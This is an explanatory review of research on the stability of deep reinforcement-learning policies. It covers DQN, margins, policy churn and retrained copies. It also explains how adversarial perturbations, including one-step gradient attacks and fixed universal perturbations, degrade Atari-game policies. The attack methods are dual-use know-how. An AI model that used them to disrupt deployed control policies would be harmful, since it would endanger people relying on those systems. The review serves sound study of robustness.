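# Are the decision boundaries of deep neural policies stable enough for safety-critical use?

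## Learned policies and the argument against relying on them

A deep neural policy is a neural network that takes in a situation and picks an action. Engineers usually train such a network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring more reward. The method became well known through games. In 2013 a group at the company DeepMind trained networks to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had thought play at that level was at least ten years away.

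Learned policies have since moved beyond games into fields where a wrong action can injure or ruin someone. A known weakness of these policies is that small changes to what they observe, some too slight for a person to notice, can change the action they pick. Whether this weakness should keep people from relying on them depends on several separate questions, and it helps to understand how the policies work first.

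### How a deep Q-network picks an action

At each step the agent, meaning the program that acts, observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r, and its surroundings move on to a new state. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. The return is the total reward the policy collects over an episode, for instance one game from start to finish. During training, programmers usually give later rewards less weight, so that the return from step t onwards is

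R = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. Published game scores are mostly plain totals with no discount.

The value function Q(s, a) gives the total future reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. An agent with a good estimate of Q needs no other plan, because it can work out Q for every available action and take the one with the highest value.

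Consider a stripped-down version of Pong, the table-tennis game, in which the paddle can move up, stay or move down. Suppose a network gives these values (the numbers are invented) for one screen and for two slightly altered copies of it:

| Screen | Up | Stay | Down | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.15 | Up |
| Altered copy A | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.15 | Stay |
| Altered copy B | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.64 | Down |

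A decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the policy switches from one preferred action to another, lies between the original and each copy. The ball is in the same place in all three rows, so the true value of each action is unchanged. If the top row is accurate, the agent loses only 0.02 in value by switching actions in copy A, but 0.47 in copy B.

For a game with a handful of positions a programmer could store Q in a table. Video screens are far too numerous for that, and Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to estimate Q instead. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, takes the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers. It has one output for each action, so a single pass through the network yields every value the agent needs to compare. Training rests on a consistency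 condition: the value of an action now should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action available next,

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

with s′ the next state and the maximum taken over the next actions a′. The training program draws past moves at random from a large store and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between the two sides. With one design and one set of training settings for all seven games they tried, Mnih and colleagues beat every earlier method on six and a human expert on three.

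That procedure corrects the network on screens that came up during play. It contains no term for screens that differ slightly from those, so the network's output on them depends on how it happens to generalise.

Some other algorithms skip Q and train a network to output a probability for each action. Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning are policies too, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists agentic and reasoning-oriented training among the field's current directions. Because these agents take text as input, researchers have to measure the distance between two inputs differently.

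### Adversarial perturbations, from images to policies

Researchers first found the weakness in networks that classify images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched by computer for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found one for every network and every sample they tried, and it was usually hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples; the change itself is called an adversarial perturbation. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits almost illegible still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

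A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a formula that needs one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. J is the loss that training minimizes, so a higher J means a worse answer. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the rate at which J rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative, so the perturbation η brightens or darkens every pixel by the same small amount ε, whichever increases J. Computing η takes about as much work as one training step.

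Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such tiny changes add up. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by ε·m·n. For the 28,224 inputs of a DQN and an ε of 0.001, that is about 28m. If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical change in the sum is ε·m·√n, or about 0.17m, assuming for simplicity that all the weights have size m. The first perturbation has 168 times the effect of the second, although both change each pixel by the same amount. A real network is not a single weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the popular designs behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply, and perturbations computed with their formula fooled a wide range of them.

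Two groups independently applied the method to reinforcement learning in 2017. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, had no labels giving the correct action for each game screen, so they assumed that a well-trained policy plays well and used its preferred action as the label y. A DQN outputs a hard choice of action, which stays the same under almost any infinitesimal change, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. To compute the perturbation, Huang and colleagues converted the Q-values into smooth probabilities, leaving the policy itself unchanged.

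They tested four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more in many cases. DQN policies were more vulnerable than policies trained by the other two algorithms. The attack often worked, though less well, when they computed the perturbation on a different policy trained for the same game, so an attacker does not need a copy of the target policy.

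A change of 0.001 is smaller than the brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image, which are 1/255, or about 0.004. Huang and colleagues point out that the altered screens become identical to the originals once converted to that format. No viewer could detect such a change, but an attacker who could alter only the stored image, and not the numbers passed to the network, could not use this attack. The other variant of the attack changed a few pixels by a lot, and in one Pong example the best such change drew a fake ball below the real one.

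Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, studied only Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected their policy and noise of up to 0.05 severely impaired it, whereas the one-step formula succeeded at far lower levels. They also tested how often an attacker has to interfere. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 per episode, had little effect, but perturbing about 120 frames chosen because the policy's value estimate showed it close to scoring was very effective. The number of switched actions is evidently a poor guide to the damage, at least in Pong, where a few moments decide the point.

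Kos and Song also mapped the policy's choices around a single frame, with one axis along the adversarial direction and the other along a random direction perpendicular to it. They described the map as "fragmented", with small steps leading from one action to another and then to a third. Several of Pong's six actions have the same effect, which could have explained some of this, but the map stayed fragmented after they merged the duplicates. Because the map covers one frame in one game, it illustrates that decision boundaries can lie close to a frame but does not show how common such boundaries are.

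### The Atari games and the impact measure

Most later evidence comes from the same source, the software that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues released in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). It lets a learning program play hundreds of games written for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. The program receives the screen image, chooses among the game's actions (between 4 and 18 in the games Mnih and colleagues used) and takes the change in score as its reward. The games became the standard test for new algorithms because they vary considerably and need very little computation to run.

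Comparing damage across games takes a common scale. For an image classifier one can count wrong labels. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, explains why that fails for a policy: a switched action might be just as good as the original, or better, and the only objective measure of performance is the reward at the end. The paper therefore reports impact, the share of a policy's achievable score that it loses under a perturbation:

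impact = (clean score − disturbed score) / (clean score − minimum score)

A policy that wins every game of Pong 21–0 has a clean score of 21, and the lowest possible score is −21. If it averages 0 under a perturbation, it loses 21 of a possible 42 points, so the impact is 0.5. An impact of 0 means no loss, and an impact of 1 means the score falls to the minimum.

The two papers define the minimum score differently. The 2021 paper uses the score the agent gets by taking the worst action in every state, while Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, uses a fixed minimum for each game. These minimums can differ, so figures from the two papers are only roughly comparable. Both papers also average ten runs per figure, so small differences between impacts should carry little weight.

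A further drawback for safety is that the measure is an average. An impact of 0.1 can come from ten games that each went slightly worse or from nine perfect games and one complete failure, and the average does not show which occurred. That difference matters in a vehicle, though not in a video game.

### The argument in five premises

In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Korkmaz (2024) observes that deep neural policies are already used in settings from biotechnology to automated finance, and argues that using deep networks to estimate value puts the stability of the policies' decision boundaries in doubt. Korkmaz's concern is that decisions can depend on non-robust features, which are input patterns that help the policy in training but that a tiny perturbation can alter. Korkmaz reports that these features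 persist even after training designed to remove sensitivity to such perturbations, and urges developers to understand these problems before they deploy a policy.

A year earlier, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023) had written in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* that driving, financial trading and healthcare decisions "cannot tolerate such a vulnerability". They state this in passing, without arguing for it. The experiments in both papers use Atari games.

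To get from those experiments to a verdict on medicine or finance takes several steps, which neither paper lays out one by one. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Deep neural policies have decision boundaries very close to ordinary inputs.
2. Crossing one of these boundaries does harm, because the new action is materially worse than the old one.
3. Inputs that cross the boundaries occur in use, whether an attacker makes them or they arise on their own.
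4. Neither training nor mathematical proof removes the problem.
5. Safety-critical reliance requires more stability than remains.

Conclusion: people should not rely on deep neural policies for safety-critical decisions.

The conclusion needs all five premises, and each can fail while the others hold. Small changes have less room to add up across four laboratory values than across thousands of pixels, so a policy with only those four inputs may have boundaries far from the cases it handles. Where boundaries are close, the actions on either side may be worth nearly the same, as with copy A in the Pong example. Even a harmful boundary matters little if nothing pushes an input across it during use. The attacks of 2017 assumed someone able to rewrite the policy's input while it runs, though Korkmaz reported in 2023 that changing the brightness or slightly rotating the picture can also sharply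 lower a score. A mathematical guarantee that covers the relevant changes would make the fourth premise false for that policy. The fifth depends as much on the surroundings as on the network. A doctor who reviews each dose, or a separate mechanism that blocks dangerous commands, reduces how stable the policy itself must be.

The 2017 attacks support the first two premises for a few Atari games but leave the last three largely open. Even if a premise were false, that would not make a policy fit for use, because a policy with perfectly stable boundaries can still have learned the wrong thing.

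## What it means for a decision boundary to be stable

The argument's first premise is that decision boundaries lie very close to ordinary inputs. The usual measure of closeness is the margin, the size of the smallest change to an input that switches the chosen action. For a policy that takes the action with the highest Q, the margin in state s is

m(s) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which argmax Q(s + δ, a) ≠ argmax Q(s, a)

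Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size, and "argmax" gives the action with the highest value. At the boundary, two actions tie for the highest value. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) defines both terms the same way for image classifiers, with labels in place of actions.

A margin means little without the norm used to measure it. The max norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Raising each of the 28,224 numbers in a DQN's input by 0.01 is a change of 0.01 in the max norm and 1.68 in the Euclidean norm.

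### From the action gap to the margin

The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. It is 0.02 for the original screen in the invented Pong example. The gap measures how much the values have to change before the action switches. How much the input has to change also depends on how fast the values respond to it.

Suppose that no action's value changes by more than L per unit of change in the input. (Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.) Let a₁ be the best action in state s, let b be any other action, and let g be the action gap. After a perturbation δ, the worst that can happen is that a₁ loses L‖δ‖ while b gains the same amount:

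Q(s + δ, a₁) ≥ Q(s, a₁) − L‖δ‖

Q(s + δ, b) ≤ Q(s, b) + L‖δ‖

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that a₁ still leads b by at least g − 2L‖δ‖. This lead is positive when ‖δ‖ is below g/(2L), so no perturbation smaller than g/(2L) can switch the action. With a gap of 0.4 and L = 20, the margin is at least 0.4/40 = 0.01. With the same L and the Pong gap of 0.02, the bound guarantees a margin of only 0.0005.

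A large gap does not by itself show that a decision is stable. Multiplying every reward by ten makes both the gap and L ten times larger, so the margin stays the same. The bound g/(2L) can also be far smaller than the true margin. For example, if a brighter screen raises the values of all the actions together, L is large but the gap hardly changes. Methods such as *CROP* (2021) use the same reasoning to certify individual decisions, after smoothing Q so that its rate of change has a known limit.

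### Why a noise test can miss a nearby boundary

A DQN has 28,224 inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose the action gap is 1.0, and some inputs widen it by 0.01 per unit while others narrow it by the same amount. Changing one pixel from black to white then closes at most a hundredth of the gap, so the policy seems very stable.

An attacker who shifts every number by ε in whichever direction narrows the gap reduces it by 28,224 × 0.01 × ε, or about 282ε. The reduction reaches 1.0 when ε is about 0.0035, less than one grey level (1/255) of an 8-bit image.

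If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, as they did in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum. Shifts of 0.0035 then move the gap with a standard deviation of 0.0035 × 0.01 × √28,224, or about 0.006, so the switch is 168 standard deviations away. At the smallest size where the attack works, only one of the 2^28,224 possible sign patterns closes the gap. At twice that size, which is still under two grey levels, the attacker needs to get only three-quarters of the signs right, while random noise is still 84 standard deviations short. Random shifts would have to be about 0.6, more than half the range from black to white, to typically move the gap by 1.0.

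This policy would not switch actions on any of a million noisy screens, even though its margin is less than one grey level. Passing a noise test is therefore very weak evidence about the worst case. The test does show how the policy performs under the kind of noise tested, which may be what a user wants to know if their sensor is imperfect but nobody is attacking the system.

The example assumes that the gap responds linearly and that all inputs matter equally. If only k inputs matter, each equally, the ratio of the aligned effect to the random effect is √k. For a policy with four laboratory values as inputs, this ratio is at most 2, so a noise test is far more informative in that case.

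Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found a similar pattern in a trained network. They generated points with 100 coordinates in which one direction carried the label and everything else was noise. They then trained a deep network that classified every test point correctly. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction. When they searched only within a random three-dimensional slice, the median was 27.9, about eleven times as far. A random direction in D dimensions typically overlaps with the sensitive one by only about 1/√D, so a random search overestimates the distance more as the number of input dimensions grows.

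### Policy churn during training

The margin compares two inputs to the same fixed network. Researchers also call a policy unstable when its actions change from one training update to the next, when a retrained copy acts differently, or when two runs that start almost alike diverge. For users of a frozen policy, whose weights no longer change, the margin matters most, because only a different input can change which action it ranks highest.

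In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single training update changes an agent's preferred action. They compared the network with a copy one update older, on screens from the agent's store of past moves in 15 Atari games. One update of DoubleDQN, a variant of DQN, uses only 32 past moves, yet it changed the preferred action in about 9% of states. For R2D2, an agent with a quite different design, the figure was about 6%. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000. Over the ten million updates of a full training run, an agent like DQN changes its preferred action about a million times in an average state.

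Much of this churn evidently does not affect performance. In Pong, the chosen action still changed in about 5% of states at each update late in training, when the score had stopped changing. Schaul and colleagues point out that many different policies can be equally good, since there are often several routes to the same result and moments when no action has any effect. They also found that most switches were between actions that are not equivalent, so duplicate buttons do not explain most of the churn. Small action gaps explain part of it, because a small error in Q can reorder the actions when the gap is narrow, whether the error comes from an altered pixel or an altered weight. A training method that widens the gaps reduced churn substantially.

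Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn more broadly, as the average change in a network's output on inputs outside the batch it has just trained on. They argue that unintended changes in the value estimates distort the next change to the policy, which in turn distorts the value estimates. In their experiments, penalising changes in the network's output on a separate batch reduced churn and improved learning.

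Churn stops when training stops. But if a system keeps learning after deployment, a margin measured before an update may not hold after it, so an operator would have to repeat the tests or limit how far each update can change the policy. The operator also cannot depend on continued learning to fix a policy's weaknesses. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reported that DQN and its successor Rainbow can lose the ability to learn when their surroundings keep changing.

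### Retrained copies

Training involves random choices, such as the network's initial weights, which programmers control with a number called the seed. A new seed gives a different network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs on a simulated running task, identical except for their seeds. When the experimenters split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves were so far apart that they seemed to come from different algorithms.

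Testing reveals differences in score, but copies that score alike and choose differently are harder to notice. Machine-learning researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as the extent to which near-equally good models disagree on individual inputs. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, found it in Q-networks that recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Networks that differed only in their random seeds had similar estimated values but recommended noticeably different doses of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. The estimates came from past hospital records and gave no way to tell which network was better.

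Even networks trained the same way that behave identically throughout a test can differ outside it. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to imitate an optimal driver in a small simulated taxi task, changing only the random seed. Using a program that checks every state a policy can reach, they found that 82 of the networks behaved identically while completing five jobs. They then gave five of those 82 networks seven jobs instead. Two never finished, one finished with a probability of 0.18, another with a probability of 0.94, and one always finished.

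Some differences in score between seeds come from variation between repeated tests, not from differences between the trained networks. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, an October 2026 study of four kinds of learned policy on a low-cost robot arm, found that a single trained network scored differently when it was tested again on the same ten object placements. Anyone comparing seeds has to subtract that variation first.

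Differences between trained copies of a policy pose no direct threat if the policy is frozen, since only one copy is in use. They matter when a regulator or hospital approves a training recipe and the supplier later retrains the network, because the approval then covers weights nobody has tested. Disagreement between copies is also a useful sign that the training data did not determine which action to take. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for situations where differently trained networks agree and asking medical experts to assess the recommendations they share.

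### Trajectories that start close together

A policy's action changes the state, and the new state determines its next action. Small differences can therefore build up over many steps even if the policy responds smoothly to each input. The standard measure of how fast differences grow or shrink is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ. Two runs that start a tiny distance d apart are about d·e^(λt) apart after t steps, as long as the distance stays small. They separate exponentially if λ is positive and converge if it is negative. When λ is positive, the time 1/λ is a rough horizon for prediction. Forecasts of the state beyond it become effectively meaningless, according to *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026).

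Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for three training algorithms on seven simulated control tasks. On simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the algorithms produced policies with negative exponents. On the four tasks with a walker or a running cheetah, all three algorithms produced policies with positive exponents, although the same bodies with no controller had an exponent of zero. In one walking task, changing the starting angle of the torso by 0.0005 degrees made the runs diverge after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied considerably.

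The reward explains part of this. Young and Pugeault (2026) note in *GIFT* that the reward for making a simulated humanoid walk depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so training does not pull the limbs back to any particular path. They fine-tuned each policy to follow its own best run in every observed dimension. With the SAC algorithm, the exponent on this task fell from 0.192 to 0.0034. If those are rates per control step, a small difference would grow ten-thousandfold in about 48 steps before fine-tuning and about 2,700 steps after it. The humanoid also fell over less. But with another algorithm, PPO, the exponent for a simpler walking figure did not fall.

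Trajectories can be stable even when the margin is small. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees crosses its decision boundary many times a day, and a slightly wrong reading makes it switch a little early or late, but the room stays within a narrow temperature band. Conversely, two simulated walkers can drift completely out of step while both stay upright. Diverging trajectories matter to a user of a frozen policy when someone has to predict where the machine will be, or when some of the paths end in a fall.

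### Policies with continuous actions

The walking policies output forces at the joints, which are continuous. Almost any change to the input changes them slightly, so these policies have no decision boundary in the strict sense. We can instead measure steepness, which is how much the action changes per unit of change in the input. If the action never changes by more than K per unit, and the machine can tolerate an error of τ in its action, then no perturbation smaller than τ/K can push the action out of tolerance. For a steering policy with K = 40 degrees per unit and a tolerance of 2 degrees, that limit is 0.05. This bound lacks the earlier factor of 2 because it involves only one output, while a switch between actions involves two competing values.

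Engineers who know the vehicle have to set the tolerance. It applies to a single action, so an error of 2 degrees that is harmless for a moment may take a car out of its lane if it persists.

Schaul and colleagues' measure of change works well for policies that sample each action from a set of probabilities. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities, and ranges from 0 when nothing changes to 1 when all the probability moves to actions that previously had none.

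### Good policies have boundaries too

A policy that always takes the same action has an infinite margin everywhere but is useless. If two situations require different actions and one can change gradually into the other, even an optimal policy has to switch actions somewhere in between. In Pong, for example, the paddle should move up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it.

A boundary of this kind usually does little damage, as the earlier inequality shows. The margin is at least g/(2L), so the gap g is at most 2L times the margin. When Q holds the true values and these vary smoothly, every input near a boundary therefore has a small gap, and taking the second-best action there loses little value. A boundary causes trouble when it is in the wrong place, meaning that the network's values tie there but the true values do not. This happened somewhere between the original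 Pong screen and altered copy B.

Smoothing away a boundary can be harmful. Suppose a car has to steer around an obstacle ahead and can pass it on either side. A policy that steers left when the obstacle is slightly to the right, and right when it is slightly to the left, has a boundary in the middle. If the steering angle instead varied continuously with the obstacle's position, there would be at least one position where the car drove straight into the obstacle. The sharp switch is better, provided the car then commits to a side, because camera noise could otherwise flip the choice at every frame and cause the same crash.

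The opposite failure, ignoring a change that should matter, is also a defect. Korkmaz lists it among the known concerns about training networks on perturbed inputs. Suppose the ball in Pong covers four pixels and moves to a new spot in all four frames of the input. At most 32 input values change, each by at most 1, so the Euclidean distance is at most 5.7. Brightening the whole screen by about nine grey levels covers the same distance. A policy that ignored every change of that size would ignore the ball's movement. The two changes differ in max norm, but that measure would fail in the same way if the ball were only slightly brighter than its background.

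A large margin is therefore desirable only for changes that do not alter the correct action. Neither norm distinguishes those changes from others, so someone who knows the task has to specify them before a measured margin can be evidence for or against a policy.

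## Input directions to which policies are highly sensitive

The attacks of 2017 mostly computed a new perturbation for each frame. They found boundaries close to many Atari frames but did not show how those boundaries relate to each other. A network could be sensitive in a different direction at each frame, or in the same few directions at almost every frame. The second case would suggest that the network learned something systematic, and it would let one fixed change disturb a whole episode. Korkmaz argues that such common directions exist and explains them by non-robust features, an idea from research on images.

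### Non-robust features in images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial perturbations work by changing patterns that do help a classifier. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average over the data:

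E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation δ to each image:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if small adversarial changes to the input can remove or reverse its correlation with the label. Suppose a feature f is 1 on every image of one class and −1 on every image of the other, but an invisible change to an image can move f by 2. The correlation between f and the label is 1 on ordinary images, and an attacker can make it −1. Standard training uses only ordinary images, so it does not penalize a network for relying on such features.

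To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph they picked a class at random, added a small perturbation that made an existing network choose that class, and labelled the result as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a dog labelled "ship", for example. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. They then assigned the labels by a fixed rule instead, so that every dog had the same wrong label and a network relying on visible content would learn wrong answers. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The new network must have learned this from the perturbations, which therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and predict their class.

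This would also explain why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same patterns. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled photographs were also fooled most often by the original perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works this way. They cite perturbations by Preetum Nakkiran that fool a network but from which a new network learns nothing useful.

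Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that these patterns are as informative as they seem. They reduced CIFAR-10 to its non-robust features and trained networks on the result by four methods. One was contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same image without using labels. With the non-robust features, it reached 43% of the accuracy it gets from the ordinary photographs, compared with 79% with the robust features. The worst of the four methods reached only 31% with the non-robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that suit one way of training. They did not test reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether policies learn such features.

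### What a non-robust feature would be in a policy

Policies have no labels, so a feature is useful if it correlates with the best action on the screens the agent encounters. Suppose that one row of pixels at the border of the Pong screen gets one grey level brighter whenever the ball is about to rise. Training would favour a network that responds to that row, and anyone who brightened the row by one level could make the paddle move the wrong way.

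There is some evidence that policies respond to odd parts of the screen. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, set one pixel at a time to zero and measured how much value the policy would lose, by its own estimate, by taking the action it preferred after the change. In RoadRunner, a chase game, the sensitive pixels for a policy with standard training were in a part of the screen that the agent cannot visit. This is consistent with reliance on non-robust features but falls well short of proof. An area the agent cannot visit can still contain useful information, as in BankHeist, where the same method picked out the fuel gauge and a player who runs out of fuel loses a life. Setting a bright pixel to zero is also a large change to that pixel, whereas non-robust features are by definition vulnerable to tiny changes.

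### A definition based on return

In the paper on shared adversarial features, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022, Korkmaz calls v a high-sensitivity direction for a policy if some step size ε meets two conditions:

- adding εv to every state the policy observes makes the expected return far lower;
- adding εr instead, where r is a random direction of the same length as v, leaves the expected return about the same.

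A simpler definition would require only that a small step along v switch the preferred action. Korkmaz rejects it because, with no correct action to compare against, a switch does not by itself show harm. Korkmaz's definition instead requires a loss of return. It therefore tests the first premise of the argument and part of the second, since the return can fall only if the policy's actions change and the new actions are worse. It also excludes any nearby boundary that can be crossed without harm. The definition sets no numerical thresholds for "far lower" and "about the same", so readers have to judge them from the results.

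A linear policy shows how a single input direction can push a policy toward the same action in every state. Each action a has a weight vector w(a), and the policy takes the action with the highest score w(a) · s, where s is the input. Adding ε·w(b) to the input raises the score of action b by ε‖w(b)‖² in every state, because the weights do not depend on the state. If the weight vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the best action leads b by 0.5, then a step slightly longer than 0.5 along w(b) makes the policy choose b. A random step of that length typically changes each score by about 0.5/√n, where n is the number of inputs. For the 28,224 inputs of a DQN, that is about 0.003.

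Korkmaz proves a more general version, in which the weight vectors may differ somewhat in length and overlap to a limited degree. If the best action's lead stays between fixed bounds, and some action b yields no reward in many of the states where the reward comes from, then w(b) is a high-sensitivity direction once the number of inputs is large enough. Deep networks are not linear, so Korkmaz tested them experimentally.

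### One direction added to a whole episode

The experiment used policies trained with Double DQN on six Atari games. Korkmaz picked a random state from one episode, computed a perturbation that moves that state across a nearby decision boundary, scaled it to a fixed length, and added the same perturbation to every state of a different episode. In another test, the state came from a different game. The fixed length was short enough that Gaussian noise of the same length, a random change to every pixel, had little effect on the score.

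Two methods supplied the directions. The Carlini–Wagner method searches for an altered state s′ that minimises c · J(s′) + ‖s′ − s‖², where J is a function that falls as the policy moves towards a wrong action and c sets the weight of J relative to the size of the change. The elastic-net method also penalises the sum of the absolute changes, so it tends to alter fewer pixels. The table gives the impact of each perturbation, which is the share of the achievable score that the policy lost.

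| Game | Gaussian noise | Same game, elastic-net | Same game, Carlini–Wagner | Other game, elastic-net | Other game, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.078 | 0.764 | 0.118 | 0.496 | 0.022 |
| RoadRunner | 0.027 | 0.961 | 0.649 | 0.816 | 0.919 |
| JamesBond | 0.038 | 0.612 | 0.019 | 0.910 | 0.304 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.054 | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.993 | 0.036 |
| TimePilot | 0.031 | 0.517 | 0.228 | 0.312 | 0.017 |
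| Pong | 0.045 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.966 |

In RoadRunner, noise lowered the policy's score by 0.027 of the achievable score. An elastic-net direction from one state of the same game lowered it by 0.961, and one from another game lowered it by 0.816. Across all the results, elastic-net directions lowered the score by at least 0.312, while noise never lowered it by more than 0.078.

The Carlini–Wagner results are much less consistent. In BankHeist, a direction from the same game had an impact of 0.118, which is within the margin of error of the noise figure, and a direction from another game did less damage than noise. In TimePilot, the same-game impact was 0.228, with a standard error of about 0.1, and the cross-game impact was 0.017. These four figures, along with the same-game figure for JamesBond and the cross-game figure for CrazyClimber, mean that six of the twelve Carlini–Wagner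 results are hard to tell from noise. So the shortest direction across the boundary in one state often has no clear effect beyond that of noise in other states, and the strength of the finding depends on the method used to find the direction.

Korkmaz also computed a fresh direction for every state, as the 2017 attacks did. In JamesBond this was nearly harmless, with an impact of 0.098 under the elastic-net method. The fresh directions pushed the policy towards a different action each time, whereas the fixed direction kept pushing it towards action 12, which stopped the agent from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, the fixed direction left the agent stuck in a spot that almost any other action would have freed it from.

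This shift towards one action is Korkmaz's main evidence for non-robust features. Of the decisions that the fixed perturbation changed, 71% went to a single action in CrazyClimber, 38% in BankHeist, 35% in JamesBond and 19% in TimePilot. In RoadRunner, 28% went to the two actions that move the player straight left, compared with about 11% if the changes were spread evenly over all 18 actions. Korkmaz reasons that if a direction moves many different states towards the same action, it probably corresponds to a pattern that the policy associates with that action. The absence of a shift would be only weak evidence against such features, because the same feature could lead to different actions in different situations.

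An attacker can produce such a shift on purpose. The 2024 survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes CopyCAT, a method in which the attacker records some screens and computes one mask per action in advance. Each mask maximizes the average probability of its action over the recorded screens. The attacker then adds the mask to whatever the agent sees.

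### Fixed perturbations in other studies

Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also looked for one perturbation that works in every state of a game. They recorded a single episode and kept the states in which the choice of action mattered most. They went through these states one by one, and whenever the current perturbation failed to change the action, they added the smallest extra change that did. They kept the total change to each pixel within a limit and stopped once the perturbation changed the action in 95% of the states. They tested Pong, Breakout and Freeway with policies trained by DQN, PPO and A2C, the last two of which do not choose actions by ranking Q-values.

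Tekgul and Marchal's strongest fixed perturbation cut the return by more than half in all nine cases when limited to 0.004 per pixel, about one grey level. At 0.01, it made a DQN policy that had won at Pong 21–0 lose by the same score. Random noise of the same size had no significant effect. They also attacked policies for two simulated walkers, which observe joint positions and speeds instead of pixels, but those attacks needed changes of about 0.2 to work well. They attribute this to the attack targeting the value estimate instead of the policy itself.

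Their study confirms that fixed perturbations work within a game and shows that they also work on agents other than DQN. The perturbations may work because Atari episodes, as they point out, differ little from one another, so a direction that works in one episode is likely to be applied to very similar screens in the next. On a classifier of varied photographs, a simpler method that averages the gradients of a few inputs fooled the classifier at most 30% of the time, compared with 78% for the method that builds the perturbation up state by state. Similarity between episodes cannot explain Korkmaz's cross-game results, however, and Tekgul and Marchal did not test perturbations from one game on another.

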